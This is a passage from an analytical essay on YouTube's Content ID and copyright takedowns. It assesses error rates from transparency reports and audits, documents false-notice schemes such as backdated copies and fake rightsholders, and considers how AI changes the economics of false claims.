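The table applies this formula to 2025. The values in the left-hand column are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Assumed share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.66 million | 0.35% |
| One in two | 17 million | 0.7% |
| One in five | 43 million | 1.7% |
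| One in twenty | 173 million | 6.9% |
| One in a hundred | 866 million | 35% |

The last row would require more than a third of all claims to be wrong, which is hard to believe, but YouTube's counts do not rule it out. The wrong-action share would be below 1% only if uploaders disputed more than about a third of the wrong claims they receive. The uncertainty about lapsed claims matters less. Even if all of them were valid, which is doubtful, the figure in the one-in-twenty row would fall from 6.9% to about 1.9%, still 20 times what it would be under the same assumption if uploaders disputed every wrong claim.

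These figures are counts of claims, not videos. YouTube notes that one video can attract several claims, for example because it contains several works or because different companies share the rights to a single work. A lawful video with three wrong claims is counted three times.

YouTube also corrects some errors without any dispute. A dedicated team looks for faulty reference files and asks the rightsholder to review them. If the rightsholder doesn't respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that uploaded NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up claiming videos from other channels that used it, including NASA's own. YouTube's breakdown doesn't list these released claims separately, so it may count the ones nobody had disputed as "unchallenged".

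Arnórsson and colleagues explain that YouTube does not ask rightsholders when a copyright expires, so a reference file can keep producing claims after the work has entered the public domain. Unless the rightsholder updates its records, correcting those claims mostly depends on each affected uploader disputing them.

### Whether few disputes mean few errors

YouTube admits that Content ID makes mistakes, but presents the dispute figures as reassuring. Its announcement of the first report, *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), emphasises "low levels of disputes relative to total claims". The report calls the dispute process "real recourse" for uploaders, because they win most of the disputes they file.

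Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* points out that a Content ID dispute, unlike a counter-notice, carries no significant legal weight. If disputing a claim is that easy, a 0.5% dispute rate is remarkably low for such a heavily criticized system. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* concludes that the rate of unjustified Content ID claims appears to be "very low", though it acknowledges some uncertainty about the claims that nobody disputed. It also notes that uploaders contested 5.2% of removals requested through YouTube's public form, about ten times the rate for Content ID. It attributes the difference to the better-qualified companies that use Content ID.

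That comparison is weaker than it looks because uploaders have much more reason to contest a removal than most Content ID claims. A removal takes down the video and normally brings a strike, while rightsholders use more than 90% of Content ID claims to monetise the video, which stays up. Uploaders would therefore probably contest removals more often even if both systems were equally accurate. Some of the gap surely reflects the quality of the senders, since YouTube's reviewers reject far more of the public form's requests as abusive, but the dispute rates alone can't show how much.

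Paul Keller (2021), of the Institute for Information Law, draws the opposite conclusion in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real*. Keller multiplies the 3.7 million disputes in the first half of 2021 by the 60% success rate to get "at least" 2.2 million unjustified actions against users. Keller adds in a footnote that the real number is probably much higher, because research by Urban and colleagues suggests that few people complain when their lawful uploads are removed.

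Keller is right that Content ID makes errors on a large scale. Even the low estimate above, which treats every lapsed claim as valid, gives millions of wrong claims in 2025. But 2.2 million is not strictly a minimum, since some of those disputes succeeded only because the claimant did not respond. If wrong claims resemble the rest, nine in ten divert revenue without hiding the video, so "overblocking" is a misleading name for most of the errors. Keller's total includes both blocked videos and diverted revenue. Urban and colleagues' evidence concerns formal takedowns, where objecting means sending a legal notice, so it doesn't establish *d* for Content ID.

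The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that fear keeps the dispute rate down. It says creators accept wrong claims because a dispute could lead to a removal, which brings a strike, and after several strikes they could lose a channel they depend on for their living. One music reviewer told the EFF that they accept every claim because a dispute could take months, and that they lose most or all of the direct income from their videos as a result.

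YouTube's figures suggest that most uploaders who dispute a Content ID claim face little risk of a formal removal. In the second half of 2023, uploaders challenged about 4.27 million claims, and 13,486 of those challenges, or one in 317, ended in a formal removal after an appeal. Most of the risk falls on those who appeal, for whom it was about one in 13. An uploader who disputes a claim but does not appeal if the claimant reinstates it runs very little risk, since YouTube says claimants answer a dispute with a removal request only "in very rare cases".

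This does not refute the EFF, because the number of disputes depends on how risky uploaders think disputing is. YouTube's own help page warns twice that the claimant can respond with a removal request and a strike, and uploaders can't cancel a dispute once they file it. For someone who lives off one channel, even a small chance of a strike may outweigh the income from a single video. The EFF's interviews are good evidence that some creators don't dispute wrong claims for this reason, but they can't show how common this is across a billion claims.

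Uploaders win about two-thirds of their disputes, which gives some indirect support to the EFF and Keller. The rate suggests that many people object only when they feel sure of their case, and that others with decent cases stay quiet. If uploaders disputed a claim whenever they had the slightest chance of winning, most disputes would probably fail. The evidence would be stronger if YouTube reported separately how many claimants agreed with the uploader and how many let the deadline pass.

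A later post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, *YouTube's Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)*, finds that concerns about overblocking "are not substantiated", but also describes the 2.7 million successful disputes as "abusive copyright actions". Neither conclusion follows from the figures, because an undisputed claim may still be invalid, and a claimant may release a claim that it made in good faith.

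The dispute rate may soon be even harder to interpret. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 YouTube began letting creators outside the European Economic Area replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental. Creators could already clear a claim by editing out the music, but now they also get a replacement soundtrack. If a creator with a licence for the original song replaces it to avoid a dispute, the wrong claim will have removed the song, and YouTube's count of disputes won't include that claim.

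## What outside tests of copyright filters found

YouTube's figures show how many Content ID claims uploaders dispute, but not how many wrong claims they accept. An outside test can find those because the testers know the copyright status of every video they upload. They can also count the infringing videos the system misses, which YouTube's figures don't include.

### The Content ID audit

For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnórsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube and kept them private. Rightsholders searching by hand would not have found them, so the results should mostly reflect automatic matching.

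Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged.

Bechtold and colleagues call the matching technology "advanced" and mostly blame the rules around it. They attribute the wrong flags to "copyright trolls", people who claim rights in works they don't own. Better software would not help, because if a false claimant supplies a public domain recording as a reference file, a more accurate system will find more of the lawful copies.

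Content ID missed videos for a different reason, which is that not every copyright owner can supply reference files. YouTube describes the system as a tool for those with "the most complex rights management needs", such as film studios, record labels and collecting societies. In the audit, the major record labels made better use of Content ID than independent labels did, and the system enforced their copyrights more effectively. Bechtold and colleagues attribute this gap primarily to YouTube's access rules.

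Lack of access is a plausible explanation, but independent labels may also have less money and fewer staff to prepare reference files. A label that has access but supplies few files would look much the same in the results as a label that YouTube turned away. Comparing the miss rates of independent labels with and without access would help separate the two explanations. Opening Content ID to more claimants would reduce the misses only if lack of access is the cause, and it could also let in more false claimants.

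### What the 45% describes

The over-enforcement rate is a false positive rate for the test videos, not the share of Content ID claims that are wrong. The table applies the audit's two rates to three imaginary sets of 2,000 videos that differ only in how many should be flagged.

| Videos that should not be flagged | Videos that should be flagged | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
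|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,500 | 225 | 825 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 675 | 275 | 71% |

The audit's false positive rate may not apply to other lawful uploads. False claimants have a reason to register old recordings that many people use, but not a stranger's holiday video. An upload that resembles nothing in YouTube's reference files will rarely attract a claim, and such uploads may be very common. The audit is strong evidence that Content ID makes many mistakes with the kinds of work tested, but estimating how many it makes across YouTube would require knowing how often people upload such works.

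### How often YouTube blocks ordinary uploads

*Playing with machines* (Gray and Suzor, 2020) used a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos. The sample dates from 2016 and 2017, according to the paper's entry in Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of copyright research.

*Algorithmic copyright enforcement on YouTube* (Gray and Suzor, 2019), an earlier paper on the project, describes how the researchers collected the videos. Every ten seconds, their software requested 50 videos that had been published on YouTube about a minute before. Two weeks after each video's publication, it checked whether the video was still available and, if not, recorded the reason YouTube gave. Of the 59 million videos collected at that stage, 508,406 were unavailable because of a copyright claim. That is about 0.9%, although the paper gives 1.2%. About 80,000 of these were blocked in the country where the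 researchers had their server and may have been available elsewhere.

Even if all 508,406 blocked videos were lawful and half of the other videos in the sample infringed, YouTube would have wrongly blocked less than 2% of the sample's lawful videos within two weeks. But the share of blocks that were wrong could be anything from zero to 100%, because Gray and Suzor did not know which of the blocked videos were lawful.

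The ceiling is compatible with the audit's 45%. Most Content ID claims divert advertising revenue but leave the video online, so a check for missing videos does not detect them. Gray and Suzor's method also misses videos that an uploader edited or abandoned after a warning during upload, and videos that YouTube blocked more than two weeks after publication.

YouTube's stated reasons for removal may also understate the role of copyright. In the full sample, the most common reason was that users had deleted their own videos, followed by account terminations, Content ID blocks and DMCA takedowns. Some of the deletions and terminations may have resulted from copyright complaints, since repeated strikes can end an account.

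Dergacheva (2023), in *Mandate to overblock*, estimated how many YouTube videos in Germany and France had disappeared because of copyright. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (2024), the researchers checked 83,676 videos in 2022. They counted videos labelled as copyright removals, plus videos that had disappeared for an unknown reason or because of a deleted account, if these belonged to categories prone to copyright enforcement, such as music, film and sport. They put the total at 2.17% of the sample, a rough estimate because someone can delete a music channel for reasons unrelated to copyright.

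To compare types of video, Gray and Suzor also trained a language model to sort videos by title and description. It placed about 13 million in four categories: full films, video game footage, sport, and tutorials on getting around copy protection. Removal rates were very high for full films and sport, and low for game footage. The tutorials were also removed often, but mostly for breaking YouTube's own rules.

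Game publishers mostly chose not to enforce their rights, so the low removal rate for games does not show that Content ID handles them accurately. When a game video was removed, the claim usually came from a music company. Removal rates depend on what rightsholders choose to enforce as well as on how much people infringe, so they do not measure error.

### When a correct match leads to a wrong claim

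A copyright claim is right only if the upload contains the work in the reference file, the claimant owns the rights to that work in the country concerned, and the uploader needed permission. The matching software checks only the first condition. Suppose that 100 videos contain the same song and 20 of them are lawful parodies. Software that finds the song in all 100 has made no matching errors, but if the owner has chosen to block every match, 20 of the blocks are wrong.

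TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* gives the account of Kaiser, a music professor who was putting copyright-free recordings online. Kaiser uploaded a video about the project with some of the music playing in the background, and received a Content ID claim less than three minutes later. The music was a 17th-century piece by Biber, in a performance first published in 1962 and therefore in the public domain under German law. Kaiser disputed the claim, and YouTube quickly restored the video. Kaiser then opened a second account to test the system with other copyright-free recordings, and soon received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

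The software may well have recognised the 1962 recording correctly. Copyright in a recording can expire in one country and continue in another, so a claim based on a correct match can be valid abroad but invalid in Germany. The audit found that Content ID does not account for these differences. In classical music, the software may also make a true matching error by confusing two orchestras playing the same piece. Kaiser's test does not show which of these happened in each case, and a handful of recordings picked by one person cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

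Copyright exceptions are harder to automate than expiry dates. Parody may be the hardest, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Automated anti-piracy systems* (2019), because even people have long struggled to agree on what the word means.

### What happened to 1,839 parodies

In *This Video is Unavailable*, Erickson and Kretschmer (2018) followed music parodies for almost five years. They took 343 songs that had been popular in the UK in 2011, found 8,299 parodies of them on YouTube, and drew a random sample of 1,839. Researchers later revisited the same addresses to see which videos had disappeared and what reason YouTube gave.

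| | January 2012 | January 2013 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still available | 1,839 | 1,471 | 1,088 |
| Removed for copyright | – | 265 (14%) | 606 (33%) |
| Missing for another or unknown reason | – | 103 (6%) | 145 (8%) |

A third of the parodies had disappeared for copyright reasons by the end of 2016. Jacques and colleagues (2018) analysed the same videos and attributed about five times as many removals to software as to manual requests, according to a later review by Erickson and Kretschmer.

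The false positive rate was 33% if every video in the sample was lawful, but nobody assessed the videos individually. US law usually treats parody as fair use, although that depends on the facts of each case. The UK had no exception for parody until October 2014, so an earlier removal may have been wrong under US law but justified under UK law. Some of the videos were straight copies or karaoke versions that people had labelled as parodies. The paper puts the share of videos without a clear parodic purpose at 13% in the text but 35% in the statistical appendix.

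Two other features of the design affect the removal rate. The sample includes only videos still online in January 2012, so it leaves out any that YouTube blocked immediately. The researchers also checked from the UK and counted videos blocked there as removed, even if people elsewhere could still watch them.

The study is more informative about which parodies disappeared. Erickson and Kretschmer estimated *hazard ratios*, which compare the risk of removal over time for videos that differ in one respect, holding the other measured factors constant. The 77% of parodies that used the original sound recording had a ratio of 1.24, meaning their risk was 24% higher than that of the others. Parodies of rock songs had a 44% lower risk than parodies of pop songs. More popular parodies and those with higher production values were also less likely to disappear.

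During the UK debate over a parody exception, music companies warned about lost licensing income and damage to artists' reputations. If those concerns had driven the removals, parodies that were popular, professionally made or mocking of the artist should have been at greater risk. Popular and professional parodies were not, perhaps because rightsholders preferred to earn advertising money from the popular ones and skilled parodists re-recorded the music, which makes a match less likely.

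The evidence on mockery is weaker than Erickson and Kretschmer suggest. They conclude that severe criticism of the original lowered a video's risk of removal, but only about 28 videos fell into the most severe group. After they adjusted for the other factors, the ratio was 0.50, with a margin of error from 0.19 to 1.36, so severe criticism could have greatly reduced the risk, left it unchanged or modestly increased it.

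Parodies that used the original recording were at higher risk, as one would expect from software that detects copied sound. Two parodies with the same joke and purpose could be treated differently because one used the original recording and the other used newly recorded music. The difference does not prove error, since copying a whole recording can also weaken a fair use defence.

### Test uploads and false notices

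In *Black Box Tinkering*, Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) uploaded pairs of purpose-made clips to Israeli hosting services to find out what triggers a removal. One clip might combine the researchers' own footage with copyrighted music, while the other contained only the footage. If a service removed the first and kept the second, the music was the likely cause. The researchers followed each clip from filtering at upload through the handling of takedown notices.

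Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)* gives these results, from data collected in 2013:

| What the service did | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered material at upload | 25% | 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

Some services also removed non-infringing clips when they received a notice, but the test was too small to measure how often such false positives occur. Each percentage for image sites could represent a single site out of ten, eight or nine. The test still showed that the same infringing picture could stay up on one site and be removed from another, and that the person who posted it might never be told why.

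The Stanford Center for Internet and Society lists several earlier experiments in which testers sent false notices about texts that were plainly in the public domain. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century political essay with ten internet providers, then complained about it under another name. Seven removed it. Researchers at Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) with one British and one American provider. The British provider removed it without question, while the American one first asked for the formal statements that the DMCA requires.

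The Dutch test covered only ten providers, so the true removal rate could have been anywhere from about 35% to 93%. It also measured only what happens after someone sends a false notice, and few lawful pages ever receive one. The Oxford result suggests that the DMCA's formalities may slow down some false complaints, but two providers are too few to show this, and a dishonest sender can sign the declaration anyway.

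Perel warned in a talk reported in IPKat's *TILTing perspectives 2017* (2017) that uploading test material may break a platform's terms of use and could count as unlawful computer intrusion under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. She and Elkin-Koren had approval from a university ethics committee and told the platforms about their experiment afterwards, but neither step removes the legal risk. Perel called for a safe harbour for researchers, like the one that protects the platforms.

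## False notices and false ownership claims

Bits of Freedom sent its false complaints as an experiment. Others send them to hide a news story, push a competitor out of search results, or collect advertising money from someone else's song. Notice and takedown suits them because the sender does not have to prove ownership, and the service usually removes the material before hearing from the person who posted it.

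### How much abuse YouTube catches

Besides Content ID, rightsholders have three ways to ask YouTube to remove a video: the public webform, which anyone can use; the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies of a video once its owner has made a valid removal request; and the Enterprise Webform, which is for trusted partners. The table gives YouTube's figures for requests made between July and December 2023, as shares of the videos targeted.

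| | Rejected as abuse | Rejected as invalid | Removed | Removals that led to a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% | 1.5% |

In 2025 the webform's abuse rate was again above 6%, more than ten times the rate across the other removal tools, according to TorrentFreak. TorrentFreak also reports about 267,000 counter-notices against webform removals, a rate of 9.9%, which implies about 2.7 million removals. Requests that YouTube rejected as abuse therefore targeted at least 160,000 videos.

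These figures include only the attempts YouTube caught, and its reviewers have less reason to suspect a trusted partner than a stranger. The 0.00% for the Enterprise Webform means they rejected almost no requests as abusive, but they may have accepted some false ones.

The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* (2021) reports that YouTube rejected 8.6% of webform requests as abusive in early 2021. That rate has since fallen by about a quarter, while the share of webform removals that uploaders contest has nearly doubled, from 5.2% to 9.9%. Uploaders may have become more willing to object, or reviewers may be missing more false requests.

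YouTube cites abuse of the webform to justify restricting access to Content ID. A false webform request usually affects one or a few videos, whereas a single bad reference file can affect thousands. In 2025, 295,531 rightsholders used the webform, and YouTube removed about nine videos for each of them. Only 4,454 used Content ID, and they made an average of about 562,000 claims each. If one dishonest partner made false claims at that rate, the total for a year would be roughly three times the number of abusive requests YouTube catches on the webform. A few very large companies probably pull the average up, but even a much smaller partner could do a lot of damage.

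Restricting access therefore makes abuse rarer but each successful case worse. Some false claimants still get in, since the Content ID audit attributed the wrong flags it found to people claiming works they did not own.

YouTube terminates tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. The company describes four common types of abuser. Impersonators use a fake name or email address, reputation managers try to remove unflattering material, competitors target rivals' videos, and backdaters falsely claim to have made a work before its real author did. The types overlap. For example, a reputation manager may backdate a copy and send the notice under an invented name.

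### Backdated copies of news stories

Someone who wants a news story removed from Google can copy it to another website and give the copy an earlier date. They send Google a notice claiming that the copy is the original and the real story infringes it, then delete the copy.

Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at the Lumen archive, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use this technique. The notices date from June 2019 to January 2022, according to Lumen. Only 30 senders were responsible. They targeted 550 domain names, mostly those of online news sites, and the stories generally concerned corruption, sexual harassment or other alleged misconduct by the same set of people. Tewari counted notices, so Google could have removed far fewer stories.

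A reviewer can't detect a backdated copy just by opening the links in a notice, though that check would have caught many of the errors in the 2013 sample of Google notices. The reviewer sees the same article on two pages, and the false one has the earlier date. To expose the fraud, the reviewer needs independent evidence of when each page appeared, such as dated captures in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The copy may also be gone if someone checks later.

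A later Lumen post, *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet*, used such captures to connect two websites. In April 2022, newsy24.ru, since closed, had the same content and appearance as newsy24.net, which was still online. More than 4,000 notices cited pages on newsy24.net as the originals. The researcher read 500 randomly chosen notices, and all of them concerned stories about alleged crimes.

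That pattern is better evidence of abuse than any single notice. A real news site protecting its work would also complain about copied sports reports and weather forecasts. None of the 500 randomly sampled notices concerned stories like these, so such notices probably made up less than 1% of the total.

The technique was in use by 2020, when *The Wall Street Journal* uncovered hundreds of cases, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*. *Shine On* also describes an earlier way to hide unwanted pages, by sending Google a fake court order. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, examined about 700 orders submitted to Google over four years and found nearly 200 of them highly suspect. He confirmed 80 as forgeries, some of which were real orders with the names changed. People willing to forge a court order are unlikely to be put off by the declarations in a takedown notice.

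Several false notices can make a writer lose more than the articles they target. York University describes how this happened to Mike Burgersburg, who criticised cryptocurrencies in a blog on the publishing platform Substack. A company called UNFT News copied several of his posts, published them under false dates and complained about each original. Substack applied its policy on repeat infringers, and Burgersburg missed the deadline for responding. By 15 July 2022 he had lost the whole blog, which Substack later reinstated.

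Governments have used false notices too. The campaign group Access Now has reported cases in Nicaragua, Ecuador and Tanzania, according to Press Gazette's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*. Nicaraguan news outlets received notices for publishing videos of speeches by the country's president, on the grounds that the outlets did not own the copyright. The videos were eventually restored.

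### Invented companies and unrelated originals

Other senders put in less effort. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) began with takedown notices that called one of the organisation's own articles "completely infringing". No lawyer would write that, so the article's author searched Lumen for the phrase and found 180 notices from supposed companies with "Media Corporation" in their names. The notices all had identical text, and the company names looked randomly generated.

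The sender could have been Eliminalia, a Spanish company that journalists had already exposed for selling this service using backdated copies, but the notices did not prove it. The search worked only because the sender had reused one odd phrase.

In March 2026 the trade publication Press Gazette investigated Clickout Media, a British company that buys news sites and fills them with AI-written articles and gambling links. Within days Google had removed the investigation from its search results, along with a follow-up by the website Search Engine Land. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes the notice against the Press Gazette investigation. An anonymous sender, using the name "US Hub", accused Press Gazette of copying an article "word for word", including its images. The supposed original was an article in *The Verge* about Google's efforts against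 manipulative search marketing, which shared only its general subject with Press Gazette's report.

Anyone who opened both links would have seen that the accusation was false. Press Gazette identified the cause because Google disclosed at the bottom of its results page that it had removed two results after copyright complaints, and linked to the notices on Lumen. Press Gazette reported the removal on 30 March, and Google had restored both articles by the next day, according to PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns*. Nobody has established who sent the notices.

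Press Gazette got its article back quickly because it noticed the removal and could publish a story about it. But Search Engine Journal points out that a disputed page can stay out of search results for some time after its owner objects.

Takedown requests may remove some news stories by accident. Berkman Klein Center's *More Local News Caught in Flood of Unrelated Copyright Takedown Requests* (2024) describes a large group of wrongful requests that listed local news articles among unrelated links. Lumen's researchers could not work out exactly how the campaign operated, but its scale and the irrelevance of the articles suggested an automated system. If so, whoever ran it may have had no interest in those stories, and carelessly designed software may have included them by mistake.

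### Notices against rival T-shirt sellers

The largest case to reach a court involves printed T-shirts. In November 2023 Google sued two people, apparently based in Vietnam, and accused them of trying to remove their competitors from its search results. Google's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that they used at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web pages. Google suspected that their notices against another half a million pages were also false.

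The notices were crude. Their senders claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and several sports teams. One sender used Musk's name to complain about a T-shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician". Others gave their company name as "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". Google also linked one defendant to a YouTube video that advertised fake copyright complaints as a way to reach the top of Google's search results in three minutes.

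Google removed many of the pages anyway. In the worst attack, between August and December 2022, the defendants targeted more than 35,000 pages belonging to one retailer that advertised heavily on Google. The retailer and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue during the Christmas season, or about $140 per targeted page. Google estimated its own loss at $2 million to $3 million.

The complaint doesn't explain how the scheme was first discovered. Google acknowledges that the pages stayed out of its results "for a period of time" before it or the websites' owners "figured out what was going on". Its investigators then traced the accounts to the two defendants.

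Google was receiving takedown requests for more than 600 million web pages a year. Even if the defendants had sent every suspect request in a single year, those requests would have made up only about 0.1% of the total. A fraud can therefore cost one retailer millions of dollars while barely changing the average quality of notices.

These are Google's allegations, which were never tested at trial because the defendants didn't respond. In September 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Google a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), permanently banning the defendants from sending false notices or opening Google accounts. The complaint had asked for damages, but Google sought no money when it requested the default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The order may be hard to enforce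 against people abroad who had already used dozens of accounts and invented names.

### Extortion and impersonation on YouTube

On YouTube, a false notice can also lead to a strike against the channel. Christopher Brady, of Omaha, Nebraska, used the threat of strikes to demand money from creators. In August 2019, YouTube accused him in its *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* of trying to "harass and extort money" from them with false allegations of infringement.

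Brady targeted three well-known creators of Minecraft videos, according to Engadget (2019). He demanded $150 to $300 through PayPal, or $75 to $200 in bitcoin, and threatened to file another copyright complaint if they refused. YouTube also accused him of a swatting attack, a hoax emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home.

Two of the victims, one with 11,000 subscribers and the other with 443,000, exposed the scheme by posting proof of the demands on Twitter. YouTube removed their strikes and closed an account belonging to Brady, but he was still sending false notices months later, according to the lawsuit (Tubefilter, 2019). YouTube eventually traced at least 15 identities to him.

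The case ended in October 2019. Brady admitted sending dozens of false notices, apologised and agreed to pay $25,000, which YouTube said it would give to a nonprofit, according to EFF (2019). That is far more than he could have made from three creators at $300 each. But YouTube had to identify him before it could sue, and it acted only after the victims complained publicly.

The game company Bungie lets fans post videos of its game Destiny 2, but in early 2022 many fans received takedown notices that seemed to come from the company's copyright agent. The notices also targeted Bungie's own channel. Bungie told fans that it had not sent them, then sued a player in *Bungie v. Minor*. Bungie alleged that the player had set up email accounts imitating the real agent's and sent 96 false notices, after the real agent had complained about some of the player's own uploads.

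Impersonation makes the check on a sender's authority almost useless. The sender impersonated Bungie, which did own the copyright in the game and had sent some valid notices itself. A reviewer who looked only at the work and the video would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

### Collecting other people's royalties

A false claimant who wants money can leave a video online and use Content ID to collect its advertising revenue.

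In late 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars in this way by posing as representatives of the rightsholders, as TorrentFreak reported. Their company, MediaMuv, claimed to own more than 50,000 songs and collected over $20 million. It used Content ID through a rights-management company that already had access. Both men pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced one of them to nearly six years in prison.

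Uploaders' disputes are unlikely to expose this kind of fraud. If someone posts a home video with a popular song in the background and a false claimant takes the revenue, the claim looks correct to the uploader, who knows that the song belongs to somebody else. Even if the uploader disputed it, they would have no right to the money. The song's real owner loses the revenue, but Content ID notifies that owner only if they have also supplied a reference file.

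Some creators with a good case are discouraged from disputing a false claim. Other uploaders may accept one in good faith and lose nothing by it, so YouTube's dispute rate misses some of these claims too. A random audit would also miss the fraud if the auditors checked only whether the uploader needed permission, and not whether the claimant owned the song.

### Samantha Shokin's recording

Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic and later put it on YouTube, where it got about 125,000 views. In October 2026 she found that YouTube had removed it after a complaint from Media Nov Records, a company founded in 2025, years after she made the recording. Gault (2026) reported the case for the news site 404 Media in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*.

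DJs had already sampled the recording of Shokin's voice in dozens of songs, one of which had more than four million views. They had bought it in a pack of folk samples from Loopmasters, which said it had not known the recording was hers. Loopmasters apologised and gave her royalties.

Media Nov was much harder to deal with. Shokin sent YouTube two counter-notices explaining that the song was in the public domain and the recording was her own. YouTube rejected both, the second time saying it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason and telling her to contact the copyright holder. She emailed Media Nov but got no reply, and she could not find a working phone number. Loopmasters also tried to reach the company and failed.

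YouTube had sent Shokin to Media Nov, the company whose ownership claim she was disputing. YouTube's refusal to forward her counter-notices left Media Nov's version in place. Media Nov did not have to defend its complaint, because the statutory procedure requires a claimant to respond only after the service forwards a counter-notice.

Media Nov began responding when a reporter contacted it, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). It promised to investigate and blamed its spam folder for the missed emails. It then asked Shokin for her original audio files, evidence of the recording and publication dates. Minutes later, it withdrew the complaint on the grounds that the video had "not generated revenue or received views", although the video had clearly received views. YouTube restored the video about 24 hours later.

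Media Nov said that it held rights connected with Philip Koutev, a Bulgarian composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963, and that it intended to take legal action. An arrangement can have its own copyright even if the tune is in the public domain, but Media Nov did not show that it owned the arrangement or that Shokin had used it. It also did not answer when 404 Media asked which work in its catalogue had prompted the complaint.

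The company's original complaint could have been an honest mistake. If its catalogue included one of the many songs that sampled Shokin, matching software would find her voice in both recordings and might treat her original as the copy. YouTube lists a similar problem, a song built on a licensed beat, among the common causes of invalid Content ID claims. A mistaken match would explain how the company could complain about a recording made before the company existed, but would not excuse its failure to check or the false reason it gave for withdrawing.

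Media Nov told 404 Media that it runs 500 YouTube channels. The reporter looked at some and found AI-made images and repetitive electronic music. The company's website claims a history going back to 1996 and advertises automated takedowns and AI that recognises its clients' music on other platforms. None of this establishes that an AI system chose Shokin's video or wrote the complaint. The clearer problem is that neither Media Nov nor YouTube corrected the removal until a journalist became involved, and most creators in her position will not get a journalist's help.

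### What AI changes in the cost of a false claim

False notices took little effort to send before language models were available. One sender could reuse the same text 180 times, and the T-shirt sellers did not bother to invent plausible company names, so a tool that made writing easier would have saved them little work.

AI matters more for false claims that each earn very little. Ignoring the risk of a penalty, a false claim is profitable on average if the gain multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost of making it. Rightsholders earned an average of roughly 70 cents per Content ID claim in 2023 and 2024. If a fraudster's successful claims earned the same and half of all attempts succeeded, each attempt would bring in 35 cents on average. Paying someone $12 an hour to spend five minutes on each claim would cost $1 per claim, so the scheme would lose money. Software that made each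 claim for one cent would leave an average profit of 34 cents, or $340,000 on a million claims.

The attack in the T-shirt case would have been profitable with or without automation. If the attackers had captured a tenth of the $140 that the retailer lost on each page, and half of their notices had succeeded, each notice would have earned them about $7. Automation mainly lets attackers target people who were previously not worth the trouble, such as creators whose videos earn a few cents.

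Ordinary software can already send a million claims, and Content ID does so from a single reference file. A fraudster still has to look like a real rightsholder, and AI can make that easier by quickly producing a catalogue of songs, artwork for hundreds of channels and a convincing company website. YouTube decides who may use Content ID partly on whether they need it, and a large catalogue is one sign of need. If fraudsters can generate that catalogue with AI, YouTube would have to check more closely who made the works and when.

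AI could also make related notices harder to connect. Tax Policy Associates found 180 related notices by searching for one strange phrase. A language model could word every notice differently and write a separate website for each invented company. Investigators would have to rely more on evidence that is harder to vary, such as payment details, shared accounts or the choice of targets. Tewari's research suggests that targets can help link notices, because a campaign to protect one person's reputation has to keep filing notices against stories about that person.

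Services can use the same technology to check notices. Using a model to compare the two linked articles in the Press Gazette case would have shown in seconds that they were different, and for a few cents a service could do the same for many notices that no employee has time to read. Comparing the texts would not catch a backdated copy, because the texts match. The model would also have to look up both pages in an independent archive, and that check would fail if the archive had not saved the real story before the fake one appeared.

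## What a wrongly targeted user can do

US law gives the target of a wrongful takedown two remedies. A counter-notice can get the material restored, and a lawsuit under section 512(f) can make the sender pay for a knowing misrepresentation. Stephanie Lenz tried both over a 29-second home video. She got the video back about six weeks after YouTube removed it, but her lawsuit lasted nearly 11 years and never reached trial.

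### Lenz's counter-notice

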